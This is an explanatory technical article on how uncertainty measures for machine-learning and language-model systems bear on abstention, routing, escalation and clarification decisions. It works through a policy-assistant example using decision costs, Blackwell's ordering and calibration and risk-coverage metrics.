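# Whether a model's uncertainty measure suits the control decision it drives

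## What is an uncertainty measure, and when does it drive a decision?

An uncertainty measure is a number, set or label that a machine-learning system uses as evidence of how likely one of its outputs is to be wrong or unsupported. Examples include the probability an image classifier assigns to "cat" and the percentage a chatbot gives when a user asks how sure it is. Traditionally, people used these measures to assess outputs after the fact. For example, a developer would sort predictions by confidence and look for errors among the least confident ones. In many current systems, software uses the measure to choose whether to return the answer, decline to give one, call a stronger model, ask the user for a missing fact or pass the case to a person. These choices are control decisions because they determine what a running system does next.

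An uncertainty measure that puts most of the errors near the top of a developer's list may still be poor at deciding which cases to send to a person. It may select the wrong cases, or far too many of them, and the score looks the same whether or not it suits that decision.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces how uncertainty moves through an assistant that answers staff questions about an organisation's purchasing and travel policies. In its example, a staff member asks whether the travel budget policy allows a laptop-purchase exception for a contractor. A search step fetches passages from the policy documents, and a small language model (a network that generates text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time) drafts an answer from them. A controller, which is ordinary code, then reads the available uncertainty measures for the draft.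 It can send the draft out, decline to answer, ask the staff member for a missing detail, pass the question to a large language model or hold the case for a human reviewer. The paper's assistant has a single model and a separate verifier; the large model is added here so that the controller can send questions to a stronger model.

### The main measures

Suppose first that the small model only has to pick one of three labels for a request: permitted, permitted with approval, or forbidden. For one request it outputs probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The highest class probability is 0.70, and many systems use that figure alone. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

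H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels.

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and, with three labels, 1.58 bits when all are equally likely. For this request, it is 1.16 bits. Another request has probabilities of 0.68, 0.32 and 0. Its highest probability is lower, which suggests more doubt, but its entropy is also lower, at 0.90 bits, which suggests less. So even these two simple measures, computed from the same output, can rank requests differently by how doubtful they are.

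A prediction set lists the labels that remain plausible at a chosen error rate. Its size measures uncertainty, so {permitted} signals less doubt than {permitted, permitted with approval}. Conformal prediction builds such sets from held-out cases with known answers, so that they contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), this guarantee requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones. It also holds only on average over all inputs, so it may not hold for a subgroup such as contractor questions.

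Ensemble disagreement is how far the predictions of several networks diverge for the same input. Developers often use five networks, trained separately from different random starting points.

The simple method fails for free text because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. "Yes, with approval" and "You may, once your manager signs off" mean the same thing, so a low probability for either string may reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the policy. The average log-probability per token, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as length-normalised scoring, has the same problem. Measuring disagreement among sampled answers avoids it. One version, semantic entropy, generates several answers to a question, groups those that share a meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten sampled answers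 amount to "permitted" and three to "forbidden", and the system takes those frequencies as probabilities, the entropy is 0.88 bits, however many wordings the ten answers used.

Stated confidence takes even less computation, since a developer just asks the model for a figure and it outputs "90%". Gillis and Trappenberg describe these self-reports as fragile, with calibration that degrades when the inputs change or when someone writes prompts to mislead the model. A probe is a small predictor that developers train on a model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to estimate whether the answer will be right. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) lists probes among the common approaches and proposes token probabilities as a simpler alternative that needs no extra training.

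The choice of uncertainty measure depends on how much access the user has to the model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) distinguishes black-box access, where a user sees only outputs, from grey-box access, where the provider also returns extra information such as probabilities. Black-box access is enough for measures based on stated confidence or sampled answers. A probe needs the model's internals, so the policy assistant might well have a probe on a small, openly released model but not on a large commercial one. Its controller would then have to compare different kinds of signal.

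Prediction sets also differ from most language-model scores in that they target a defined property, the rate at which the set contains the truth. Gillis and Trappenberg judge most language-model scores to be heuristics, because researchers validate them by their correlation with errors, and because semantic entropy and stated confidence have no guarantee that holds when the model, prompt or domain changes.

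### Calibration, ranking and the two kinds of uncertainty

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the small model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to a hundred drafts and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The result depends on the choice of bins.

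Ranking quality is how well a measure gives wrong outputs higher uncertainty scores than right ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. It is often measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

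Good calibration does not imply good ranking, or the reverse. A model that is right on 80% of questions and attaches 0.80 to every draft is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every draft gets the same score. A model that attaches 0.99 to every right draft and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. A rule that releases drafts above 0.90 would block everything from the first model and release everything from the second, including its errors. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) relays a practical example from systems that generate several lines of reasoning for one question and weight the vote among them by confidence. In these systems, methods with good overall calibration often do poorly at separating right lines from wrong ones within a single question.

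Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is the part of the expected loss that better knowledge would remove, and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is the part that would remain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates irreducible uncertainty with a picture of a two-digit number so damaged that 41 and 11 are equally good readings. More training pictures would not settle which number it was. A model that has never been trained on a certain style of handwriting has reducible uncertainty, which examples of that style would reduce.

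Ensembles can estimate how much of a prediction's uncertainty is reducible. Suppose two networks must choose between "permitted" and "forbidden". If both output 50/50, their average is also 50/50, and all three distributions have an entropy of 1 bit. If one network is certain of "permitted" and the other is certain of "forbidden", the average is still 50/50 with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0. The standard decomposition subtracts the networks' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction and treats the difference as reducible uncertainty, which is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. A controller that receives only the averaged prediction cannot distinguish the two cases.

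Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention and depends on the chosen model class and inputs. Suppose a question to the policy assistant does not mention whether the laptop is for an employee or a contractor, and the rules differ. Further training cannot remove the doubt if the model sees only that text, so the doubt counts as irreducible. Asking the staff member one clarifying question would remove it completely. The right label therefore depends on whether the system may ask, and a controller that declines whenever doubt is labelled irreducible would turn away a question it could easily have answered.

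### From a score to an action

An uncertainty measure usually drives an action through a threshold, a value at which the action changes. Mucsányi and colleagues describe Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector that first proposes between a thousand and a million boxes in an image and scores each for how likely it is to contain an object. The system then discards the low-scoring boxes and classifies the rest, without anyone inspecting the scores.

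Abstention means declining to answer. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the policy assistant sends the drafts that meet it and, for the rest, tells staff that it cannot answer. If 80 of 100 drafts meet the threshold and 4 of those 80 are wrong, its coverage (the share of cases it answers) is 80% and its selective risk (the average loss on those cases, here the error rate) is 5%.

Developers can tune a threshold by trial on past cases, but Dobriban describes an alternative with a guarantee. Suppose the organisation will accept refusals on at most 10% of questions and has 99 representative past questions. It runs the model on each of them, computes a loss score for every answer and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest score. The assistant then refuses any question whose score exceeds the threshold. A new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the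 combined ranking, so the probability that it is refused is 10%. This argument assumes only that old and new cases are interchangeable, so it would also hold if the score were a random number. The guarantee therefore limits how often the assistant refuses, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant refuses the right questions.

Routing sends a case to another model or procedure, usually a stronger and more expensive one, as when the controller passes the laptop question to the large model. Escalation hands a case to a person before the system continues, as when the controller holds a draft for the reviewer. Usage varies in the literature. For example, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses "escalation" for a hand-off from a junior model to a stronger one, which is routing by these definitions.

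A controller may use more than one threshold. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controller that applies two thresholds to a risk score, a weighted sum of four terms, one of which is 1 minus the model's confidence. If the score is at or above the high threshold, the controller escalates the case to a person. If the score is between the two thresholds and the model intended to answer, the controller asks a clarifying question instead. In all other cases, it keeps the model's chosen action. Because the score combines confidence with other terms, the size of the confidence value matters as well as how it ranks cases. Rescaling confidence could therefore change which cases reach a person, even if their ranking by confidence stayed the same.

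### Diagnosis and runtime control

Zhang and colleagues describe a broad shift from using uncertainty as a passive metric, attached to a finished output, to using it as an active signal that steers the system while it runs. One system they tabulate calls an external tool when semantic entropy crosses a threshold. But a score for a finished output can also drive a decision, so timing doesn't quite separate the two uses. In the policy assistant, the controller uses a finished draft's score to decide whether the reviewer sees the draft.

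Xia and colleagues distinguish five decision roles. They assign a role to each use of a signal, so the same signal can have several roles.

| Role | Use of the signal | Example in the policy assistant | What the role demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | To inspect, rank, triage or warn, without by itself settling the next action | A developer reads through the week's least confident drafts | Useful ordering or triage value |
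| Runtime control | To settle what happens next in the current run | The controller holds a draft for the reviewer | A stable threshold or reliable abstention |
| Cross-run adaptation | To change behaviour in later runs | The team raises the confidence threshold for contractor questions | No separate demand given |
| Communication | To shape how far someone relies on an output or checks it | The staff member sees a note that policy coverage looks incomplete | Faithful and interpretable presentation |
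| Assurance support | As evidence for release, restriction or rollback | An audit record shows that contractor questions often need review | Scope, traceability and coverage, more than numerical calibration alone |

Diagnosis and runtime control demand different things of an uncertainty measure. Suppose an update to the small model raises every confidence figure by 0.05 and changes nothing else. The developer's list of doubtful drafts keeps the same order, so the measure is as good for diagnosis as before. But all the drafts that used to score between 0.75 and 0.80 now meet the controller's threshold of 0.80 and go out without review.

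Xia and colleagues conclude that a signal may be adequate for one role and inadequate for another, and they warn that its adequacy for the control decision it triggers "is not always verified". One result is what they call role mismatch, in which a system takes a quantity that its developers introduced for diagnosis or ranking and uses it as a gate or trigger, with no clear account of whether it supports that stronger use. The warning is a judgement from a literature survey and does not establish how often the fault occurs or how much harm it does.

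Checking whether an uncertainty measure is adequate requires knowing what it should track, which depends on the decision. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that for systems that work through many steps, the key quantity is how much intervening now would change the outcome, rather than the probability of failure. The same holds for a single question to the policy assistant. Even if a draft is almost certainly wrong, passing it to the large model may help little when the search step found nothing about contractors, because the large model would also have to guess.

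## What does a system need to know before it abstains, routes or escalates?

The best next step is the one with the lowest expected total loss, so a controller must be able to compare the losses of the available steps. Suppose the organisation behind the policy assistant uses a common unit and assigns a loss of 10 to a wrong answer, 2.5 to declining to answer, 0.5 to a call to the large model, 2 to a review by a person and 0 to a right answer. The expected loss of an answer is then 10 times its probability of being wrong. The controller needs to know different numbers to work out the expected total for different steps.

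### Abstaining

Let p be the probability that the small model's draft is wrong. Sending the draft costs 10p on average and declining costs 2.5, so the controller should decline when p is above 0.25. More generally, if an error costs e, a refusal costs r and a right answer costs k, sending the draft costs pe + (1 − p)k. The controller should decline when

p > (r − k) / (e − k).

Chow's rule comes from work on machines that recognise characters from the signal of a read head (Chow, 1957). Chow assumed that the character style and noise statistics were known, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the general solution and notes that the best system never has to randomise, because one decision is always at least as good as any mixture of decisions.

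When an organisation sets a confidence threshold, it implies how bad it considers a refusal relative to an error, even if it never wrote that down. The threshold of 0.80 in the previous section is right only if a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error.

The rule does not need the exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for two labels. If a refusal is penalized 0.2 times as much as an error, the classifier should predict the positive label whenever its probability is above 0.8, and knowing that it is above 0.88 or 0.96 changes nothing. A measure can therefore be quite wrong about p and still lead to all the right refusals, as long as it puts each case on the right side of the threshold.

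An entropy threshold sometimes cannot separate the requests a controller should answer from those it should decline. The previous section compared a request with label probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 with one at 0.68, 0.32 and 0. If those probabilities are accurate, the chance of error is 0.30 for the first request and 0.32 for the second. With a refusal cost of 3.1, the controller should answer the first and decline the second. No entropy threshold can do this, because the first request has the higher entropy. This problem does not occur with two labels, because entropy then always rises with the error probability. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) relates error probability to the entropy that remains after an observation through bounds, which allow such reversals.

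The refusal cost may also differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines it as a function of the input, c(x). Declining to answer does little harm when a staff member is browsing the travel rules, but a lot when their flight leaves in an hour. The right threshold on p then depends on the case, so a controller with one fixed threshold can make the wrong decision even if it has the exact error probability.

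In practice, a system has only estimates of the class probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and refusals when these estimates are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class.

A misplaced threshold adds more loss when more cases lie near it. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's 1970 result that, on the curve plotting errors against refusals, the slope equals the threshold. For example, if a wrong answer has a loss of 10, a refusal has a loss of 2.5, and the drafts' error probabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.5, a threshold of 0.25 makes the assistant refuse half of the questions and answer 6.25% of all questions wrongly. The average loss is then 10 × 0.0625 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.875, compared with 2.5 for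 either answering or refusing everything. At the threshold, refusing another hundred questions would avoid about 25 errors, which removes 250 in losses from errors and adds 250 from refusals. Moving the threshold to 0.15 or 0.35 raises the average loss by only 0.1, because answering and refusing have nearly the same expected loss for the questions affected.

### Routing

Passing the question to the large model adds 0.5 to the expected loss from that model's errors. If p and q are the error probabilities of the small and large models, routing has a lower expected loss than sending the small model's draft when 10p is greater than 10q + 0.5, which means the call must lower the error probability by more than 0.05.

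The small model's error probability only sets an upper limit on that improvement, so low uncertainty can rule out routing, but high uncertainty isn't enough to justify it. At p = 0.04, a call can save at most 0.4, so it is never worth 0.5. At p = 0.30, a call might save almost 3 or nothing.

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, derive the rule for a system that can answer, route or abstain. They measure the reducible part of the weak model's expected loss as the amount that an oracle, an ideal predictor that outputs the true probability of each label, would remove. The rest is irreducible. If a call costs α and abstaining costs β, the cheapest step follows from two comparisons:

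- If the reducible loss is at least α, routing is no dearer than answering. The system should route when the irreducible loss is below β − α and abstain otherwise.
- If the reducible loss is below α, the call isn't worth its price. The system should answer when the total loss is below β and abstain otherwise.

If the system may abstain, the controller therefore needs to know how much expected loss would remain after calling the large model, as well as how much the call would save. Suppose the small model's error probability is 0.60 and the large model's is 0.30. A call then reduces expected loss by 3.0, six times its price of 0.5. But the remaining expected loss is also 3.0, so routing costs 3.5 in total, while declining costs only 2.5.

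Peale and colleagues use this derivation to explain why routers that rely on confidence alone often waste calls. These routers send the most uncertain questions to the stronger model, including questions so ambiguous that no model could do well on them.

Their theory assumes that the oracle is at least as good as the weak model on every input. This isn't guaranteed when the oracle is a commercial large model. Whether a call is worth its price depends on how much loss that particular model would remove, which may be much less than the reducible loss.

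### Escalating

Holding a draft for the reviewer has an expected loss of 2 plus 10h, where h is the reviewer's error probability. Escalation is right when that loss is lower than the expected loss of every other step. With these values, a review is better than a refusal only if h is below 0.05, however unsure the models are. The controller therefore needs an estimate of how well the reviewer would do on the case, which research on learning to defer also tries to predict.

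Peale and colleagues extend their result to several advisers with different prices, including panels of human experts. They treat each expert's opinion as a random draw from the true distribution of labels for that input, so paying for one opinion on an ambiguous question can make the result worse. Suppose 70% of experts would label a request as permitted and 30% as forbidden, and the correct label is another draw from the same distribution. A model that outputs "permitted" is wrong 30% of the time, while a single expert is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

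That assumption suits tasks such as image labelling, where experts look at the same input as the model, but not tasks where the reviewer knows something that isn't in the input, such as an exception the finance department agreed to by phone.

### Asking for information

A clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply could help the controller choose a better next step. The value of information is the expected loss from the best step chosen without the reply, minus the expected loss from the best step chosen with it. The controller should ask when this value exceeds the loss from asking.

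In the laptop example, if 70% of the staff who ask mean an employee's laptop, which the policy permits, and 30% mean a contractor's, which it forbids, the small model's draft answer of "permitted" has an error probability of 0.30. If the controller can only answer or decline, it should decline, with an expected loss of 2.5. If it can first ask whose laptop it is, the model is wrong 4% of the time after either reply, so the expected loss from answering falls to 0.4. The reply is therefore worth 2.1, and the controller should ask if the loss from delay and annoyance is less than that. The calculation starts from 2.5 rather than 3.0, the expected loss from answering immediately, because the controller could already have declined.

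A reply can also reduce uncertainty without improving the decision. A routine answer might have an average error probability of 0.04, and asking for the staff member's department might reveal that it is either 0.02 or 0.06, with equal chances. The controller would send the answer in both cases, so its average loss stays at 0.4.

*Finite Reliability Representations* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) draws the same distinction for controllers of physical systems, such as ground vehicles and robot arms. Methods that use entropy look for where uncertainty can fall the most, while Yoon and Kim check whether the remaining uncertainty could change any action. A controller whose estimate of the state of the world is very uncertain may need no more detail, because every action has nearly the same value across the possibilities. More detail may still be needed when the estimate is almost certain, because a small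 change in it would make another action better.

### Questions with the same error probability

The rules can lead to different decisions on questions that look identical to the small model. In question A, two policy documents contradict each other, and even the reviewer often follows the wrong one. In question B, the answer lies in a long passage with nested exceptions, which the large model can follow. In question C, the search step missed the rule for contractors, so both models guess, but the reviewer knows the rule. Question D is a routine question about meal allowances.

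| Question | Error probability: small model, large model, reviewer | Answer | Decline | Route | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contradictory documents | 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 | 3.0 | **2.5** | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| B: difficult passage | 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.5 | **1.0** | 2.5 |
| C: missing rule | 0.30, 0.30, 0.02 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | **2.2** |
| D: routine | 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | **0.4** | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

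The small model's error probability is enough to separate the routine question from A, B and C, but not to choose the best step for those three. The measure is perfectly calibrated and equals 0.30 for each, yet the best step is to decline A, route B and escalate C.

A controller that receives only the 0.30 has to treat all three cases alike. If they are equally common, the average loss is 3.0 for answering, 2.5 for declining, 2.6 for routing and about 3.07 for escalating, so the controller does best by declining every time. A controller with all the error probabilities in the table would have losses of 2.5, 1.0 and 2.2, an average of 1.9. The difference of 0.6 is the regret, and better calibration can't reduce it because the 0.30 is already perfectly calibrated.

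### When is a measure adequate?

That 0.6 is also the value of the information that the measure leaves out. This suggests a definition. An uncertainty measure is adequate for a decision if knowing more would not change the step, or would save less than a stated amount. Writing S for the measure, C(a) for the expected cost of step a in a given case and δ for the stated amount, the condition is

E[C(step chosen from S)] − E[min C(a)] ≤ δ,

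where E is the average over the cases the system meets and the minimum runs over the available steps. For questions A, B and C, the small model's error probability is adequate if the organisation tolerates a regret of 0.6 per question, and inadequate if it tolerates only 0.5.

The second term assumes a controller that knows the error probabilities for each case, but not whether a particular draft is wrong. A controller that knew which drafts were wrong would send out the 70% that are right and incur no loss on them. No realistic measure comes close to that, so nearly every measure would count as inadequate if the definition used that controller as its benchmark.

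Regret can come from what the measure leaves out or from how the controller uses it. Suppose an update shrank every reported error probability in the same proportion for the earlier drafts, whose error probabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.5, so that a draft with a true value of 0.35 showed 0.25. A controller that kept its threshold of 0.25 would send out drafts it should have held back, raising the average cost from 1.875 to 1.975. The reported figures would still contain as much information as before, and lowering the threshold to about 0.18 would bring the average cost back to 1.875. No change of threshold would help with A, B and C. A developer who finds too much regret should therefore try other thresholds before looking for another measure.

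Peale and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers only part of this regret. They compare their router with the best one that takes the same step on all inputs for which the weak model makes the same prediction. To match it, their router needs to estimate how the true probabilities vary among those inputs. A confidence of 0.70 may come from a group of questions that would each split labellers 70/30, or from a group in which 70% are clearly permitted and 30% clearly forbidden. An oracle would help only with the second group. A single label per question can't distinguish the two groups, so the method needs a calibration set in which several people have labelled each input independently.

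If the estimated mixture of label distributions is within a distance ε of the real one, and no prediction loss exceeds B, the router's total loss, including penalties for routing and abstaining, is at most Bε above that benchmark's. With B = 10 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. The guarantee holds for all such penalties and for every bounded proper loss, meaning a bounded loss that is lowest in expectation when the prediction gives the true probabilities. But the benchmark treats questions with the same prediction alike. Its total loss on questions A, B and C would be 2.5, so the guarantee does not cover the regret of 0.6.

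### Why the verdict depends on costs and actions

Adding an option can make an adequate uncertainty measure inadequate. If the policy assistant can only answer or decline, it should decline A, B and C, and relying on the small model's error probability causes no regret. Once the organisation connects the large model, a fully informed controller would route question B to it and have an average loss of 2.0, so the regret rises to 0.5. Adding the reviewer raises the regret to 0.6, even though the measure and its calibration haven't changed.

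The average regret also depends on the mix of questions. If only 3% of questions are like A, B and C and the rest are routine, the regret averages 0.018 per question, and the organisation may reasonably ignore it.

Changing the cost of a review can even reverse which of two signals is better. Suppose the controller receives the small model's error probability and one yes/no flag that marks a single kind of question. The flag might mark contradictory documents, difficult passages or a missing rule. The table gives the regret on A, B and C when a review costs 2 and when it costs 0.5, assuming the controller uses each signal as well as possible.

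| Signal | Regret when a review costs 2 | Regret when a review costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's error probability only | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| With a flag for contradictory documents | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| With a flag for difficult passages | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| With a flag for a missing rule | 0.27 | 0.17 |

At a review cost of 2, the flag for difficult passages is the most useful because it lets the controller route question B and decline the others. When the review cost is low, the reviewer can handle B at the same cost as the large model, so that flag no longer saves anything. The flag for contradictory documents, previously the least useful of the three, now removes all the regret because the controller only has to identify which questions it should not send to the reviewer.

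In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as good as another for every set of costs and actions exactly when someone could reproduce the second signal from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, without another look at the case. He called the signals experiments, so his result is known as the comparison of experiments. If the second signal can be reproduced this way, a controller with the first can produce the second for itself and follow whatever rule works best with it, so it never has to do worse. If the second signal can't be reproduced this way, it does better than the first for some set of costs and actions.

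The full set of error probabilities is at least as good as any of the flags in Blackwell's sense, because a developer could compute each flag from it. But a developer can't compute the flag for one kind of question from the flag for another, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank the flags, and which one is better depends on the losses from each outcome. Likewise, for many pairs of uncertainty measures, neither is better in general because neither contains all the relevant information in the other.

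Blackwell's ordering also does not depend on how a signal is scaled. The shrunken error probabilities from the earlier example are as informative as the original ones, because either set can be computed from the other. But a controller with a fixed threshold makes worse decisions with the shrunken set. A sufficiently informative measure is therefore adequate only if the decision rule uses it properly.

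Yoon and Kim prove that adding random noise to a sensor's readings can't make two beliefs about the world easier to tell apart from those readings. If a share λ of the readings is replaced by readings unrelated to the state of the world, the distinguishability of the two beliefs is multiplied by exactly 1 − λ. They caution that a noisier sensor may reduce the number of distinctions a controller needs to make in some systems and increase it in others.

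Peale and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in practice. On synthetic data in which reducible and irreducible loss varied separately, routing by total uncertainty did much worse than routing by estimated reducible loss, even with a well-calibrated weak model. On three real datasets with several human labels per item, one of images (CIFAR-10H) and two of sentence pairs (SNLI and ChaosNLI), routing by total uncertainty did about as well as most other methods once the weak model was calibrated. They attribute this to a high correlation between total and irreducible loss across the groups of predictions, which may come from how they trained the models or grouped the predictions.

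So total uncertainty can be adequate for routing, but a developer has to check the data to find out. These experiments can't show how often questions like C occur, because their oracle was the distribution of human labels, never a large model that fails on the same questions as the small one.

The same paper also tests what happens when the loss changes. When the loss stayed the same, a predictor trained to estimate the saving from routing did well, and on some datasets it did better than the paper's own method. On the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, the predictor became less useful as the loss moved further from the one it was trained on. The paper's method kept working because it stores the predictions and human labels for each group and calculates the losses only when it makes a decision.

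### A formal version for repeated decisions

Many controllers act more than once, so small mistakes can add up. Yoon and Kim give a condition that limits their total. They group beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible states of the world, into cells. Within a cell, the long-run value of each action varies by at most ε, and they call the largest such variation the cell's decision diameter. The controller then chooses one belief to represent each cell and takes the best action for that belief.

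The loss from a single step is at most 2ε. The chosen action may be worth up to ε less for the actual belief than for the representative, and the truly best action may be worth up to ε more. If the controller gives a reward one step later γ times the weight of a reward now, with γ below 1, the losses add up to at most

2ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 20ε, so a tolerance of 0.01 at each step allows a total loss of up to 0.2. The proof doesn't depend on how a developer found the cells, so the bound would apply to any grouping that meets the condition, including one produced by an uncertainty measure.

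The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, so a measure can fail it and still lead to the right step every time. If questions A, B and C form one cell, the cost of routing varies from 1.0 to 3.5 within it, so the decision diameter is 2.5. For a single decision, the bound allows a loss of up to 5.0. The largest actual loss from any choice of representative is 2.0, which occurs when the controller treats question A as C and escalates it. The bound is loose partly because it counts variation in the cost of every action, including actions that are never the best choice.

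Yoon and Kim developed the theory for physical noise in sensors and actuators, and applying it to a language-model workflow would require estimates of how much each step is worth in the long run. For a single decision, the comparison is simpler, and the quantities to estimate are these:

| Decision | Decision-relevant quantity | Measures that track it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The expected loss of the answer, compared with the cost of abstaining | A calibrated error probability, or any score that puts each case on the right side of the threshold |
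| Route | The expected loss that the stronger model would remove, compared with the price of the call, and the loss that would remain if the system may also abstain | Separate estimates of reducible and irreducible loss when the stronger model is close to an oracle; otherwise, a predictor trained on the results of both models |
| Escalate | The person's expected loss plus the cost of review, compared with the cheapest other step | The reviewer's error rate on similar past cases, alongside estimates for the other steps |
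| Ask for information | The expected fall in the cost of the best step after the reply, compared with the price of asking | An estimate of how likely each reply is and what the best step would cost after it |

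## Do good calibration and ranking scores show that a measure suits abstention?

Published evaluations of an uncertainty measure usually report its expected calibration error and AUROC, and some also report the area under a risk-coverage curve. None of these figures depends on how bad a wrong answer or a refusal is, but the right threshold for abstaining does. A measure can therefore score well and still lead the policy assistant to decline the wrong questions.

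### Calibration error and AUROC

A low expected calibration error means that the controller can trust the reported probabilities on average, but, as the first section showed, they may not distinguish one draft from another. In the earlier example, the drafts' error probabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the loss is 10 for a wrong answer and 2.5 for a refusal. A measure that reports 0.25 for every draft is perfectly calibrated, but the controller then has to treat all drafts alike. Its average loss is 2.5 whether it answers or refuses, compared with 1.875 if it had each draft's own error probability. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that a constant prediction is easy to certify as calibrated but has no practical use.

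AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the scores' values. The perfectly ranking model in the first section gave right drafts 0.99 and wrong ones 0.98, so a threshold of 0.90 released them all. If a fifth of the drafts are wrong, the average loss is 2.0. A threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 would cut that to 0.5. Such a threshold is easy to find with a set of marked past drafts, but the AUROC of 1 doesn't show that the threshold needs changing.

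A modest AUROC doesn't show that a measure is unsuitable, either. If the measure gave the exact error probability of each of the evenly spread drafts, the controller would always choose the better step, yet the AUROC would be only 0.72. Some drafts with a 10% chance of error turn out wrong and some with a 40% chance turn out right, so ranking them by probability can't fully separate the wrong drafts from the right ones.

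### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk across those levels, so lower is better. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) describe AURC as the most common metric for comparing abstention methods across thresholds, and argue that it gives too much weight to confident errors.

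The excess weight comes from the averaging. With 20 drafts, the most confident one counts in the selective risk at all 20 levels of coverage, first as the only draft, then as one of two, and so on. Its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. The least confident draft counts once, with a weight of 1/20. An error in the most confident draft therefore adds about 72 times as much to the area as an error in the least confident one.

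Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, with declined cases included in the total. In the first section's example, with a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%, the generalised risk is 4%. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors across thresholds. Here, the weight of an error falls in equal steps from the most confident position to the least. When all errors count the same, AUGRC depends only on the AUROC and the accuracy, acc:

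AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)².

The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, so the formula shows how far a measure is from ideal selection. For the evenly spread drafts, AUGRC is 0.125 with random scores, 0.083 with exact error probabilities and 0.031 with a perfect ranking. More than half of the gap between random and perfect therefore comes from chance in the outcomes, which better estimates of the error probability can't remove. A real measure does worse than the exact probabilities because it puts some drafts in the wrong order. Recalibration that only rescales the scores can't fix this, because the order stays the same. A controller can perform even worse if developers set its threshold using too few past drafts, or drafts unlike the new ones.

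AUGRC is still an average over thresholds, so it can't show which of two measures is better at a particular threshold. Suppose measures X and Y rank the same ten drafts by confidence. Two of the drafts are wrong, and each draft stands for a tenth of the assistant's workload. X ranks the wrong drafts first and last, while Y ranks them fifth and sixth.

| | Measure X | Measure Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
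| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lowest average loss when a refusal costs 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Lowest average loss when a refusal costs 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Y has a much better AURC than X, and the two measures tie on the other two metrics. But X is better when each refusal adds 2.5 to the loss. With X, the controller can avoid one of the two errors by declining only the least confident draft, whereas with Y it has to decline six drafts to avoid both. When a refusal adds only 1, avoiding both errors outweighs the six refusals, so Y is better. Either measure can reduce the loss at a well-chosen threshold, even though an AUROC of 0.50 suggests it is no better than chance.

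The choice of metric also changes which methods look best on real data. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three changed on five of the datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. A few confident errors, out of 446 errors overall, caused much of the difference, and the photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabelled. So AURC may penalise a method for faults in the test data.

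Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC for developing and comparing methods, and treat evaluation at a fixed threshold as a separate task. For that task, the curve is more useful than the area under it. With the policy assistant's losses, the average loss at any threshold is

10 × generalised risk + 2.5 × (1 − coverage),

so a developer can find the best threshold for each measure from its curve and then compare the losses.

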